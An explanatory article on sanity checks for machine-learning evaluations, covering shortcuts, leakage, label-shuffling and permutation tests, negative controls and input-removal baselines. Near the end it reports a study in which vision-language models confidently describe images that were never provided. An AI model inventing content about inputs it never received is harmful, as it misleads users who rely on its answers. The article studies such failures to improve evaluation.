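# Sanity checks for machine-learning models: testing on altered data whether a model learned what was intended

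## What is a sanity check, and why is a good test score not enough?

In machine learning, a sanity check is a test that researchers run to check whether a score means what they think it means. They alter the data, task or model so that they know in advance what the result should be. Suppose a program names the animal in a photograph and is nearly always right. Its developers can paint the animal out of every picture and score the program again. If it works by looking at animals, it should now do no better than guessing. If it still names them correctly, something else in the pictures reveals the answer.

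People also use "sanity check" more loosely. In *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, Ehud Reiter (2025) uses it to mean spending an hour or two reading through some data, model outputs and evaluation results, looking for anything strange. This is worth doing and finds plenty of bugs, but it can miss faults that produce plausible results. For example, a score of 84% on a hard task usually doesn't look strange, even though 100% would. The stricter kind of check depends less on noticing something odd, because researchers decide the expected result beforehand.

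### Training data, test data and accuracy

A machine-learning model is a program with many adjustable values. Instead of writing its rule by hand, developers collect examples, attach the correct answer to each (the label, such as "cow" or "spam"), and run a procedure that adjusts the values until the model's outputs mostly match the labels. These examples are the training data. Because a model could match their labels by memorising them, developers hold back part of the collection, normally a random part, and use it only for scoring. Accuracy is the share of this held-out test data that the model gets right. A model that does well on the training data but badly on the test data has overfitted, meaning it has learned peculiarities of the training examples.

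Accuracy means little without a baseline to compare it with. Michael Lones (2024) points out in The Gradient's *Why Doesn't My Model Work?* that a model that gives the same answer to every input scores 90% if 90% of the test examples have that label. When researchers expect a score to collapse, it should fall to this baseline, which is seldom zero.

Randomly splitting data into training and test sets guards against memorisation but little else. Statisticians call the two sets independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., which means roughly that the same process produced both, so accidental patterns in the training set also appear in the test set. If a photographer happened to photograph all the cows in the morning, the test photos also show cows in morning light, and a model that responds only to that light will pass the test.

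### Stars and moons

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example of a model that scores well without learning what was intended. They trained a small three-layer neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. Its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing on pictures where position no longer went with shape, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes.

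A rule based on shape and a rule based on position give the same answer for every picture in the training data and the i.i.d. test data, so they have the same accuracy. Testing on more pictures from the same source would not change that. A picture with a star in the top left corner distinguishes them, because the shape rule gives "star" and the position rule gives "moon". Geirhos and colleagues mention that a rule that counts white pixels would also have passed the ordinary test, because the moons were smaller than the stars. Testing on shapes of random size would expose that rule. Researchers call test data that differ systematically from the training data out-of-distribution, or o.o.d.

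Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis (2020), in The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, argue against concluding that the network got the task wrong. Position and shape both solve the training data, so nothing in the set-up gives a reason to expect the network to use one over the other, although humans strongly prefer shape. What a network learns also depends on its design. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have relied on position in this way.

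That was a toy network, but far more capable models can also reach a right answer through the wrong rule. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a more recent case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a keynote at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. Mitchell's group gave OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The group also asked the models to state the rule in words. When the models' grids were correct, their stated rule was the intended one about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. This evidence is indirect, because a stated rule may not be the one that produced the answer, but accuracy alone would not have shown the difference.

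### Shortcuts, confounders, leakage and contamination

Position in the star pictures is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the answer in the training and test data but is not what the developers wanted the model to learn. Cows are the standard example from real photographs. Most cows in image collections stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues cite classifiers that recognise these cows well but fail to recognise cows on a beach.

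A *confounder* is a variable linked to both the input and the label. Lones reports that in many collections of chest images from the Covid pandemic, sick patients were more often lying down for the scan, while people standing up tended to be healthy. Posture was a confounder because it changed the image and was also associated with illness. Many of the resulting models predicted posture well and Covid badly. The confounder comes from how the data were collected, and a model takes a shortcut when it uses the confounder to predict the label.

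*Leakage* is information about the test answers that reaches the model through a mistake in preparing or splitting the data. Lones gives the example of models that predict premature birth. Their developers had enlarged the data with artificial examples derived from the real ones, a common practice, but did so before setting the test data aside. As a result, some training examples were derived from test examples, and vice versa. When reviewers repeated the work in the right order, performance dropped from nearly perfect to not much better than random.

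*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes questions or answers from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. When a student's simple model scored 100% on a difficult task, Reiter told the student that contamination was the probable cause. Contamination is harder to confirm or rule out with large language models, which train on huge amounts of text from the internet. Lones notes that outsiders may be unable to tell whether the training data included the test set.

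Contamination, leakage and shortcuts need different fixes. Fresh questions from the same source will deal with contamination and most leakage, but a shortcut will still work on them because, for example, the cows in the new photos are also standing on grass.

### Clever Hans

Psychologists ran into the same difficulty long before computers. In 1904 a horse named Hans, owned by the teacher Wilhelm von Osten, was famous in Germany for answering questions in arithmetic, reading and music by tapping a hoof. A committee that September found no trickery. The psychologist Carl Stumpf wrote in a report that December that the committee had looked only for tricks and had left the question of how Hans did it to a scientific investigation. He denied that it had declared the horse's abilities genuine, though retellings, including Mitchell's, often say that an official inquiry did.

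Oskar Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, carried out that investigation and described it in *Clever Hans*. Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner did not, so that the horse's fatigue or confusion could not explain a failure. With number cards, Hans tapped correctly in 98% of the trials when the questioner had seen the card and in 8% when nobody present had. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the two men repeated them knowing the total.

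Tests with large blinders then showed that Hans relied on seeing the questioner. He answered 89% of questions correctly when the questioner was in view and 6% when the questioner was not. Pfungst eventually saw that questioners, without realizing it, leaned forward slightly after asking and gave a tiny upward jerk of the head when the taps reached the right number. He learned to make these movements on purpose and could then draw any of the horse's responses without asking a question. This is better evidence for the explanation than Hans's failures alone.

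An earlier round of the blinder experiment shows that a system can pass a sanity check while still depending on a cue, if the alteration only partly removes that cue. Von Osten had supplied blinders that were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could be sure whether Hans had peered round them. Hans got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted such trials as ones without sight. Counted that way, Hans would have seemed to answer about half the questions correctly without sight, and so not to need the visual cue.

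### Negative controls and placebo tests

Laboratory scientists often include a run with the key ingredient left out, so that any effect in that run must come from something else. In 2010, Marc Lipsitch, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Ted Cohen brought this idea to epidemiology under the name *negative control*, meaning a case in which a sound method should find nothing. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), a valid negative control in the Lipsitch framework requires that the exposure under study not cause the control outcome and that the control outcome be open to the same biases as the real one.

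*Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* (2026) gives an example from a study of whether Covid vaccines cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The researchers worried about things that changed over the same months as vaccination, such as lockdowns and other infections, so they also ran the analysis on swimmer's ear. No evidence links swimmer's ear to the vaccine, but the researchers expected lockdowns and infections to affect it much as they affect myocarditis. If the vaccine had appeared to affect swimmer's ear, that would have pointed to a fault in the method.

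Social scientists call their version a placebo test, after the inert pill used in drug trials. Dreber, Johannesson and Yang could not establish who invented it, but in their sample of economics journals it was uncommon in 2009 and then spread quickly. *Placebo tests deserve a model, not just a glance* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, explains that economists may repeat an analysis on data in which the treatment did not occur. *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, 2023) sorts the tests by whether the researcher swaps the outcome, the treatment or the population. Its main example is a study which found that Ukrainian precincts with better reception of Russian television news voted more for pro-Russian parties. Those precincts may have leaned towards Russia anyway, so the researchers swapped the treatment for reception of Russian sports channels,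 which showed no such link with the vote. They also swapped the population and found that the quality of the ground signal had no relation to support for Russia among Ukrainians with satellite television, who did not rely on that signal.

Eggers and colleagues use Bayes' rule to work out how much such a result can prove. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the test raises an alarm when the study is sound, and *p*₁ the probability that it raises an alarm when the study has the suspected flaw. An alarm multiplies the odds that the study is sound by *p*₀/*p*₁, and no alarm multiplies them by (1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₁). The test is informative only if *p*₁ is larger than *p*₀. If *p*₀ is 0.05 and the test is sensitive, say *p*₁ = 0.8, the absence of an alarm multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.2, or nearly five. If the test is weak, say *p*₁ = 0.1, the factor is 0.95/0.9, about 1.06, and the reader learns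 almost nothing. Yet researchers tend to present the absence of an alarm from a weak test as validation. Even a sensitive test can mislead. According to *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats*, two opposite biases may cancel out, and an alarm may come from a bias that the main analysis does not share.

### What to alter, and what should happen

An epidemiologist studying a vaccine has to find an ailment that the vaccine cannot cause to use as a control, but machine-learning researchers can usually create their own control because they can change the data, the task and often the model. The main checks differ in what the researcher changes and what result to expect if nothing is wrong.

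| What changes | Check | Expected of a sound system | Rival explanation under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Label-shuffling test: reassign the labels at random, retrain and rescore | Score collapses to chance | The procedure yields good scores with nothing to find |
| Inputs | Input-removal test: take away the part that should be needed, such as the image | Score collapses to the floor | The remaining cues are enough |
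| Inputs | Counterfactual pair: two inputs that differ in one chosen respect | Answer changes, or stays, as stated in advance | The model responds to some other feature |
| Inputs | Reworded benchmark questions of equal difficulty | Score holds | The model has memorised the originals |
| Rules | Counterfactual task: the same procedure under new rules, such as addition in base 9 | Answers change, score holds | The model recalls familiar answers |
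| Claimed ingredient | Placebo: a stand-in that lacks the active part | The improvement collapses | Something that came along with the ingredient did the work |
| Model | Null model: a system known to lack the ability, such as an agent that does nothing | Score collapses to the floor | The benchmark rewards systems without the ability |

The "system" being tested can be something other than the model. Shuffling the labels tests the whole procedure of training and scoring, and a null model tests the benchmark. Researchers can also test a tool for explaining models by applying it to a network with random weights. The tool's explanation should differ from the one it gives for the trained network.

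Each check tests only the rival explanation in its own row. Moving the stars exposes a network that relies on their position, but a network that counts white pixels would still pass. If a failed check shows that a crude cue is enough for a high score, the dataset is a poor measure of the ability, but Geirhos and colleagues caution against inferring that networks cannot acquire the ability at all.

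A dispute in infant psychology, recounted by Mitchell, shows how many rival explanations a result can have. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched a wooden shape struggle to climb a hill while one puppet helped by pushing it up and another hindered it by pushing it down. Nearly all the babies then reached for the helper, which the experimenters took as a preference for kindness. They had controlled for some other explanations, such as a simple liking for upward movement. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scenes, the babies preferred the hinderer, and when the climber bounced in both, they showed no preference. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the new scenes had made the climber's goal harder to see. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant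 preference for the helper. Mitchell considers such exchanges essential to progress but still rare in the evaluation of AI.

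## What does shuffling the labels reveal, and what does it miss?

The label-shuffling test measures the score a model reaches when there is nothing to learn. Shuffling doesn't change the inputs or the number of examples with each label. It removes only the relation between inputs and labels. Statisticians call this a permutation test and used it long before machine learning.

### The procedure

1. Run the whole pipeline on the real data, from preparing the inputs to scoring on held-out examples, and record the score.
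2. Shuffle the labels among the examples.
3. Rerun the whole pipeline on the shuffled data with the same settings, and record the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *B* times, with a fresh shuffle each time.
5. Compute *p* = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (*B* + 1).

The *p*-value estimates how often a score this high would occur if the labels had no relation to the inputs. The added 1s count the real labelling, which is one of the possible arrangements. They also keep *p* from reaching zero. With 100 shuffles, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or 0.0099.

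*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) gives examples with 100 shuffles each. A simple classifier built on BIOT, a model already trained on EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity, scored 0.836 at telling people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. The shuffled scores averaged 0.503 and none reached 0.836, so *p* was 0.0099. A classifier built on a similar model, REVE, scored 0.670 at telling Alzheimer's from another dementia. Its shuffled scores averaged 0.517 but varied more, and nine of the 100 were at least as high as the real score, so *p* was 0.099.

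The average of the shuffled scores matters as well as the *p*-value. If the average is clearly above chance, the pipeline scores well when there is nothing to learn, and something is wrong even if the score on the real labels is higher.

### Two null hypotheses

A null hypothesis is the assumption of no effect that a test tries to reject. In 2010 Markus Ojala and Gemma Garriga described two permutation tests for classifiers, each with its own null hypothesis. One test shuffles the labels, and its null hypothesis is that inputs and labels are independent. A small *p*-value is evidence that they are linked and that the classifier learned the link, but it doesn't show what the link is.

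Their other test leaves the labels alone and shuffles the features, the separate measurements that make up an input, within each class. The researcher shuffles each gene's values separately among the ill patients, then does the same among the well patients. Each gene keeps its relation to the illness, but its values are no longer matched with the other genes' values from the same patient. The null hypothesis is that the features are independent of one another within each class.

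Suppose people are ill when two genes are both active or both inactive, and well when only one is active. Neither gene alone predicts the illness, so a classifier that does well must be using the combination, and its score falls to chance after this shuffle. If a classifier's score holds after the shuffle, the classifier is not benefiting from combinations of features, and a simpler one that weighs each feature separately may do just as well.

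### Networks that fit random labels

The scores in a label-shuffling test must come from held-out data, because a large neural network can memorise random labels on its training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained a version of Inception, a standard image-recognition network. It reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures and 9.78% on the test pictures, about the 10% expected from guessing. With the real labels and the same settings, it again reached 100% on the training pictures but 85.75% on the test pictures, so the training score alone could not distinguish real labels from random ones.

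The result also held on the much larger ImageNet dataset, which has about a million pictures in 1,000 categories. A larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels, although the researchers had not adjusted the training settings for them. Networks could even fit the labels when the researchers replaced the CIFAR-10 pictures with random pixels.

The networks' ability to fit random labels was a problem for the usual theory of why models do well on new data, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains. If networks generalised because they could represent only simple rules, their training and test errors would be close together. Random labels force the test error up, so the training error should have been high too, but it was almost zero. Regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage a model from fitting noise, did not explain the results either. Inception's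 test accuracy on the real CIFAR-10 labels dropped only from about 89% to 86% without it, and the ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels with it. However, one older network, AlexNet, failed to fit random labels under one such technique.

Networks also memorise when they train on real labels. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave each ImageNet picture a random label alongside its real one. The main network learned only from the real labels, while one extra layer on top was trained to predict the random ones. By the end of training, this layer got about 70% of them right, so the network's internal description of a picture was often specific enough to single it out. When the researchers trained the network to suppress this, its accuracy on new pictures rose by 1.5 percentage points,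 to 68.5%. The same change made a different network perform worse on another dataset, so memorisation can sometimes help real learning.

### Randomised labels in chemistry

Chemists who predict a molecule's activity from its structure call the label-shuffling test Y-randomisation, after the usual symbol for the label. In *KANEL*, Koptev, Krainov and colleagues (2026) used a version of it on models that pick promising molecules for laboratory testing. One of their datasets has 299,377 molecules, of which 1.36% are active. Their main score is the share of active molecules among the 128 the model ranks highest. For a model using one common description of molecular structure, this share fell from 0.82 to 0.32 when they randomised half of the labels.

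Koptev and colleagues interpret such drops as evidence that the models learned real relations between structure and activity. But 0.32 is more than 20 times the share of active molecules in the dataset. This may not indicate a problem, because half of the labels were still informative. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that test accuracy declined steadily as they corrupted more labels, and reached chance only when all were random. A half-randomised dataset therefore can't show whether performance falls to chance when there is nothing left to learn, which is the purpose of the test.

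Even a full shuffle would not show whether a model was relying on families of molecules. Chemists often make molecules in families with the same core structure, and a random split puts members of one family in both the training and the test data. A model could then score well by recognising families. Shuffling the labels molecule by molecule would also break the link between family and label, so the score would fall whether or not the model had relied on that link. Koptev and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the data by core structure could give different results.

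### Features chosen too early

The label-shuffling test is good at exposing leakage, provided that the researcher reruns everything. Suppose a researcher has measurements of 10,000 genes, all unrelated to an illness, from 100 patients, half of whom are ill. The researcher calculates how strongly each gene correlates with the illness across all 100 patients and keeps the 20 genes with the strongest correlations. With 100 patients, the correlation for an irrelevant gene varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the top 20 out of 10,000 will have correlations stronger than 0.3 by chance.

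The researcher then cross-validates by dividing the patients into five parts, training on four, scoring on the fifth, and rotating until each part has served as the test set. But the researcher has already used the test patients' labels to choose the genes, so the chance correlations tend to hold among the test patients too. A simple classifier that combines the 20 genes will score around 90%, when its accuracy on new patients would be about 50%.

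Now the researcher shuffles the labels and repeats every step, including the choice of genes. The procedure finds 20 other genes that happen to fit the shuffled labels, and the score is again around 90%, which exposes the leak. But if the researcher keeps the original 20 genes and only retrains the classifier, the shuffled scores fall to about 50%. The real score then gets the lowest possible *p*, and the test appears to confirm a discovery. Choosing the genes afresh within each training portion fixes the leak.

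Korkmaz (2026) describes *bioLeak*, a software package for finding data leakage, and reports a simulation in which leaky data preparation produced an AUC of 0.99 even though the data contained no real signal. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen well one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Korkmaz also warns that a permutation test without refitting the model to the shuffled labels does not isolate leakage.

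It also matters which labels the researcher shuffles. *PRAISE* (Achterweust, Groot Nibbelink and colleagues, 2026), a guide for scientists who don't program, recommends shuffling the training labels and retraining to look for leakage, with an AUC near 0.5 as the expected result. If the test labels stay unshuffled and the features are already chosen, this check would miss the leak in the gene example, because the classifier would learn a random rule and score about 50% on the real test labels.

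### Two hospitals

Confounders are harder to detect than leaks of this kind. Suppose hospital A supplies 90 ill and 10 well patients, and hospital B supplies 10 ill and 90 well. A model that has learned only to identify the hospital from a mark on the image can answer "ill" for A and "well" for B, and be right for 180 of the 200 patients, or 90%.

A full shuffle mixes the labels across both hospitals. Each hospital now has about 50 "ill" and 50 "well" labels, so knowing the hospital doesn't help predict the label. The retrained model scores about 50%, which counts as passing the test. But the shuffle removed the link between hospital and label along with any link between illness and label, so the result doesn't show which link the original model used.

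To separate them, the researcher can shuffle the labels within each hospital. Hospital A still has 90 "ill" labels, now on random patients, and the model that uses only the hospital still scores 90%. Since its score on the real labels is no higher than its scores on the shuffled ones, there is no evidence that it learned anything about the illness.

| What the model can read | Real labels | Full shuffle | Shuffle within each hospital |
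|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hospital | 90% | about 50% | 90% |
| Only the illness, perfectly | 100% | about 50% | 82% |

The model in the bottom row reaches 82% even though it can't see the hospital. In hospital A, 90% of the patients look ill and 90% of the shuffled labels are "ill", so looks and labels agree for 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of patients. The agreement is also 82% in hospital B. Looks still predict the shuffled labels because patients who look ill are more likely to come from hospital A, where most of the labels are "ill". The 82% therefore doesn't show that the model relied on the hospital. The difference between 100% and 82% shows that the model learned something the hospital can't account for.

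Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues made this mistake and later corrected it. Their 2018 paper, *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, studied models that detect Parkinson's disease from phone sensor readings taken while people walked. In their data, people with the disease were older and more often female than those without it. The models had an AUC above 0.81. When the researchers shuffled the labels within six groups defined by age and sex, the AUC was still around 0.7, which they took as a measure of how much the models had learned about age and sex.

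*Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues, 2019) showed that this measure is biased. Let *X* be a feature, *Y* the illness and *A* the confounder. For a linear model with standardised variables, the average covariance between the feature and the shuffled labels is θ_XA θ_AY + θ_XY θ_AY², where each θ is the strength of one link. The first term is the confounder's contribution, which the researchers wanted to measure. The second comes from the illness itself and disappears only if the illness has no effect on the feature or the confounder has no link to the illness. In the bottom row of the table, the first term is zero. The link between hospital and illness is 0.8, so the second term is 0.64, which alone produces the 82%.

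Shuffling within groups also requires researchers to know the confounder and to have recorded it in enough detail. In the walking study, splitting age into only two bands failed to account for much of age's effect. If hospital A had supplied only ill patients, shuffling within it would have changed nothing, because all its labels would have been the same.

A full shuffle can provide evidence against memorisation, but it doesn't rule out spurious correlations, though researchers sometimes claim it does. Rashidi, Bain and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data*, trained a network on brain scans from 108 people to predict how well they performed on spatial tasks. After they shuffled the scores on one of the tasks, the network could still fit its training data but did no better than chance on the test data. They concluded that its performance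 on the real scores reflected genuine signal "rather than artifact, memorization, or spurious correlations". But if older people did worse on the tasks, for example, the network could rank people by signs of age in their scans, and shuffling the scores would have broken the link between age and performance too.

### One person, many recordings

Medical datasets often contain many recordings from each person but only one diagnosis. If recordings from the same person are in both the training and the test data, a model can recognise the person and repeat the diagnosis it saw in training. Shuffling the labels recording by recording will not reveal this, because a person's recordings then have conflicting labels and recognising the person no longer helps. Researchers can instead shuffle the diagnoses among people and give all of a person's recordings the same new label. A model that recognises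 people will then score as well as before, even though signs of the disease no longer predict the labels.

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, did this with voice recordings from 11 people with Parkinson's disease and 11 without, using at least 100 recordings from each person. With shuffled diagnoses, the AUCs centred on 0.95. The AUC with the true diagnoses lay in the middle of the shuffled values, so the model had learned to recognise people and little or nothing about the disease. A model based on how people tapped on their phones also recognised individuals, but its true AUC was higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, which suggests that it had also learned something about the disease.

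The same problem appears in a more recent EEG dataset on depression, described in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*. Researchers trained a classifier to recognise people, without showing it any diagnoses. When they then looked up the diagnosis of each person it named, the resulting predictions had an AUC of 1.000. A model trained on the diagnoses had an AUC of 0.9996 on short segments of recording when segments from the same person could be in both the training and test sets, and 0.939 when they could not. These data may well contain a real signal of depression, but the near-perfect score is not evidence for it.

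Putting all of each person's recordings in either the training data or the test data removes this shortcut. Some researchers had objected that such a split gives the model too little variety to learn from, so its lower score partly reflects poor training. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found signs of this in their own data, but replied that the remedy is to recruit more people and that poor training alone could not explain the gap in scores between the two kinds of split.

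### A proof by contradiction

In *Beyond Perfect Scores*, Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026) turned this kind of shuffle into a general test for biomedical models. They noticed that many published models with near-perfect accuracy had trained on thousands of images or more from only tens of specimens. They call each specimen, patient or bacterial strain a bucket, and all images from a bucket share a label.

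They decide which labels to shuffle with the potential-outcomes framework, which statisticians use to reason about cause and effect. It compares what happened to something under the treatment it received with what would have happened under another treatment. Here the label is the treatment, and every image in a bucket receives the same one. The null hypothesis is that the images contain no sign of the label, so they would have looked the same if their bucket had received the other one. In that case, the model should do equally well however the labels are distributed among the buckets. A clearly better score with the real labels contradicts the null hypothesis.

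The researchers retrain the model for each possible arrangement, or for a sample when there are too many. Their *p* is the share of arrangements that score at least as high as the real one. When they use every arrangement, they don't need to add 1, because the set already includes the real labelling. Having few buckets means having few arrangements, which limits how small *p* can be.

They first tried the test on handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. Each digit served as a bucket, and they could add a cue by rotating all the digits in one class. They then applied it to microscope images of bacteria and to Raman spectra, which record how a sample scatters laser light.

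| Task | Model | Accuracy | *p* | Lowest possible *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no rotation | Small convolutional network | 98.51% | 0.908 | 0.004 |
| Digits, one class rotated by 10° | Small convolutional network | 99.70% | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Antibiotic resistance, microscope images | ResNet-18 | 72.00% | 0.312 | 0.004 |
| Telling two species apart, microscope images | ResNet-18 | 77.04% | 0.048 | 0.008 |
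| Which of two antibiotics suits the bacteria, spectra | Simple network | 75.00% | 0.105 | 0.0002 |
| Same task | Improved network | 77.80% | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Methicillin resistance in *Staphylococcus aureus*, spectra | Simple network | 80.20% | 0.800 | 0.1 |

A model's accuracy is often a poor guide to its *p*-value. The model for methicillin resistance is more accurate than the improved network for choosing antibiotics, but it scored just as well with most arbitrary groupings of the strains. The two networks for choosing antibiotics differ by less than three percentage points in accuracy, but their *p*-values differ by a factor of about 100.

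A model's accuracy can be real even when *p* is high. The network that sorts unrotated digits does put new pictures of a 3 or an 8 in the right class. But it has learned ten separate shapes, because the digits from 0 to 4 share no feature that the others lack. If an eleventh digit existed, the network would have no basis for classifying it. The distinction matters in medicine because a new patient is like an eleventh digit.

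A high *p* can also come from a model that is too good at learning buckets. A small vision transformer, another type of image network, scored 97.23% on the digits when one class was rotated by 45°, yet *p* was 0.336. Wadduwage and colleagues suspected that the model did so well with every arrangement that the real one could not score much higher than the others. They built a much weaker transformer, and its *p* fell from 0.588 without rotation to 0.012 at 45° and 0.004 at 90°. This supports their explanation, which implies that a high *p* from a strong model is weak evidence that a signal is absent.

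The methicillin result has a different weakness, which is that the data contain only two resistant strains and three susceptible ones. There are only ten ways to assign those labels to five strains, so *p* can't fall below 0.1, and no model could have met the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers tried three models, all of which had *p*-values of 0.8 or more, and read this as a consensus that the spectra contain no sign of resistance. It is safer to conclude that five strains are too few to tell.

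A low *p* also needs careful interpretation, because it can come from a shortcut. In another trial, the researchers sorted pictures of clothing into two arbitrary classes and gave one class a red tint. Without the tint, a convolutional network scored 93.66% with a *p* of 0.412. With the strongest tint, it scored 100% with a *p* of 0.004. They count this as a success, because the tint was the signal they had planted. In a real dataset, a tint like this would be a shortcut. If a laboratory had photographed all its resistant bacteria on one day and all the others on the next, a difference in lighting could produce the same low *p*.

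## What does it mean when a model scores well without the evidence?

Shuffling the labels shows whether there is anything to learn, but not which part of the input a model learned from. An input-removal test checks this more directly by removing the part the model should need, such as the picture when the question is about a picture.

Researchers can remove the evidence in two ways. They can train a new model on inputs without it, which measures how well the rest of the input predicts the answers in that dataset. Or they can remove the evidence only when testing a model that is already trained, in which case the score also depends on how that model responds when something is missing.

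### Judging a sentence without its premise

Some of the best-known early cases come from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The Stanford dataset for this task, SNLI, has about 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

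Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label scores only 34.3%. The workers who wrote the hypotheses had habits that revealed the labels. For a true hypothesis, they often replaced "dog" with "animal". For a neutral one, they added a purpose, such as "to catch a stick". For a contradiction, they used words like "nobody", or "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" was another sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

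Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran this test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). On six of them, their hypothesis-only model clearly beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label. On one of those six it scored 86.6%, while the best published result for models that saw both sentences was 80.6%. On the other four datasets it did no better than the baseline, so datasets for this task don't necessarily contain such cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well when language models, rather than crowd workers, write the hypotheses.

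Gururangan and colleagues then divided the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three standard models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. But the best model must also have used something else, because it scored more than twice the baseline on the hard examples, all of which the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.

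### Questions about pictures, without the pictures

Visual question answering had a similar problem. In VQA, the standard dataset of the time, the answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is" was "tennis". Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, point out that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time. People had written the questions while looking at the pictures, so they tended to ask about a clock tower only when the picture contained one. A model given only the questions scored 48.2% overall, compared with 60.4% for the best model that was also given the pictures.

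To fix this, Goyal and colleagues showed crowd workers each question with 24 pictures similar to the original. The workers chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that sees only the question must get at least one picture in such a pair wrong. On the balanced data, the same question-only model fell to 41.4% and the best model to 54.2%. Balancing removed some of the credit for guessing from the question, but seeing the picture helped about as much as before. The best model led the question-only model by 12 points before balancing and 13 after.

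The question-only score remained well above zero partly because workers could not find a suitable picture for 22% of the questions. For example, it is hard to find a photograph where the answer to "Is the woman flying?" is yes.

### Six benchmarks with the images left out

Vision-language models, which take both images and text, are now tested on medical and university-level exams. For *Mirage*, published in March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) first wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them to leading models with no pictures attached. Every model they tested confidently described the missing pictures more than 60% of the time on average, a behavior the researchers call a mirage. When asked to name the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with supporting anatomical detail.

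They then ran four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six established benchmarks, with and without the images. Three benchmarks were medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM), and three were general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). The prompts were the same in both conditions, so they referred to an image even when none was provided. The multiple-choice prompts also told the model that it must select an answer.

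The *mirage score* is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. The averages for the four models were between 70% and 80%. The averages for the benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

A high mirage score is less striking when guessing is easy. The VQA-RAD questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would get about half of them right. A model that scored 75% with images and guessed randomly without them would have a mirage score of 67%. One way to correct for this is to subtract the chance rate from both accuracies before dividing. The table shows the corrected scores for the nine cases in which Asadi and colleagues give exact counts, taking chance as 20% for questions with five options and 25% for those with four.

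| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (five options) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (five options) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
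| MMMU-Pro (four options) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

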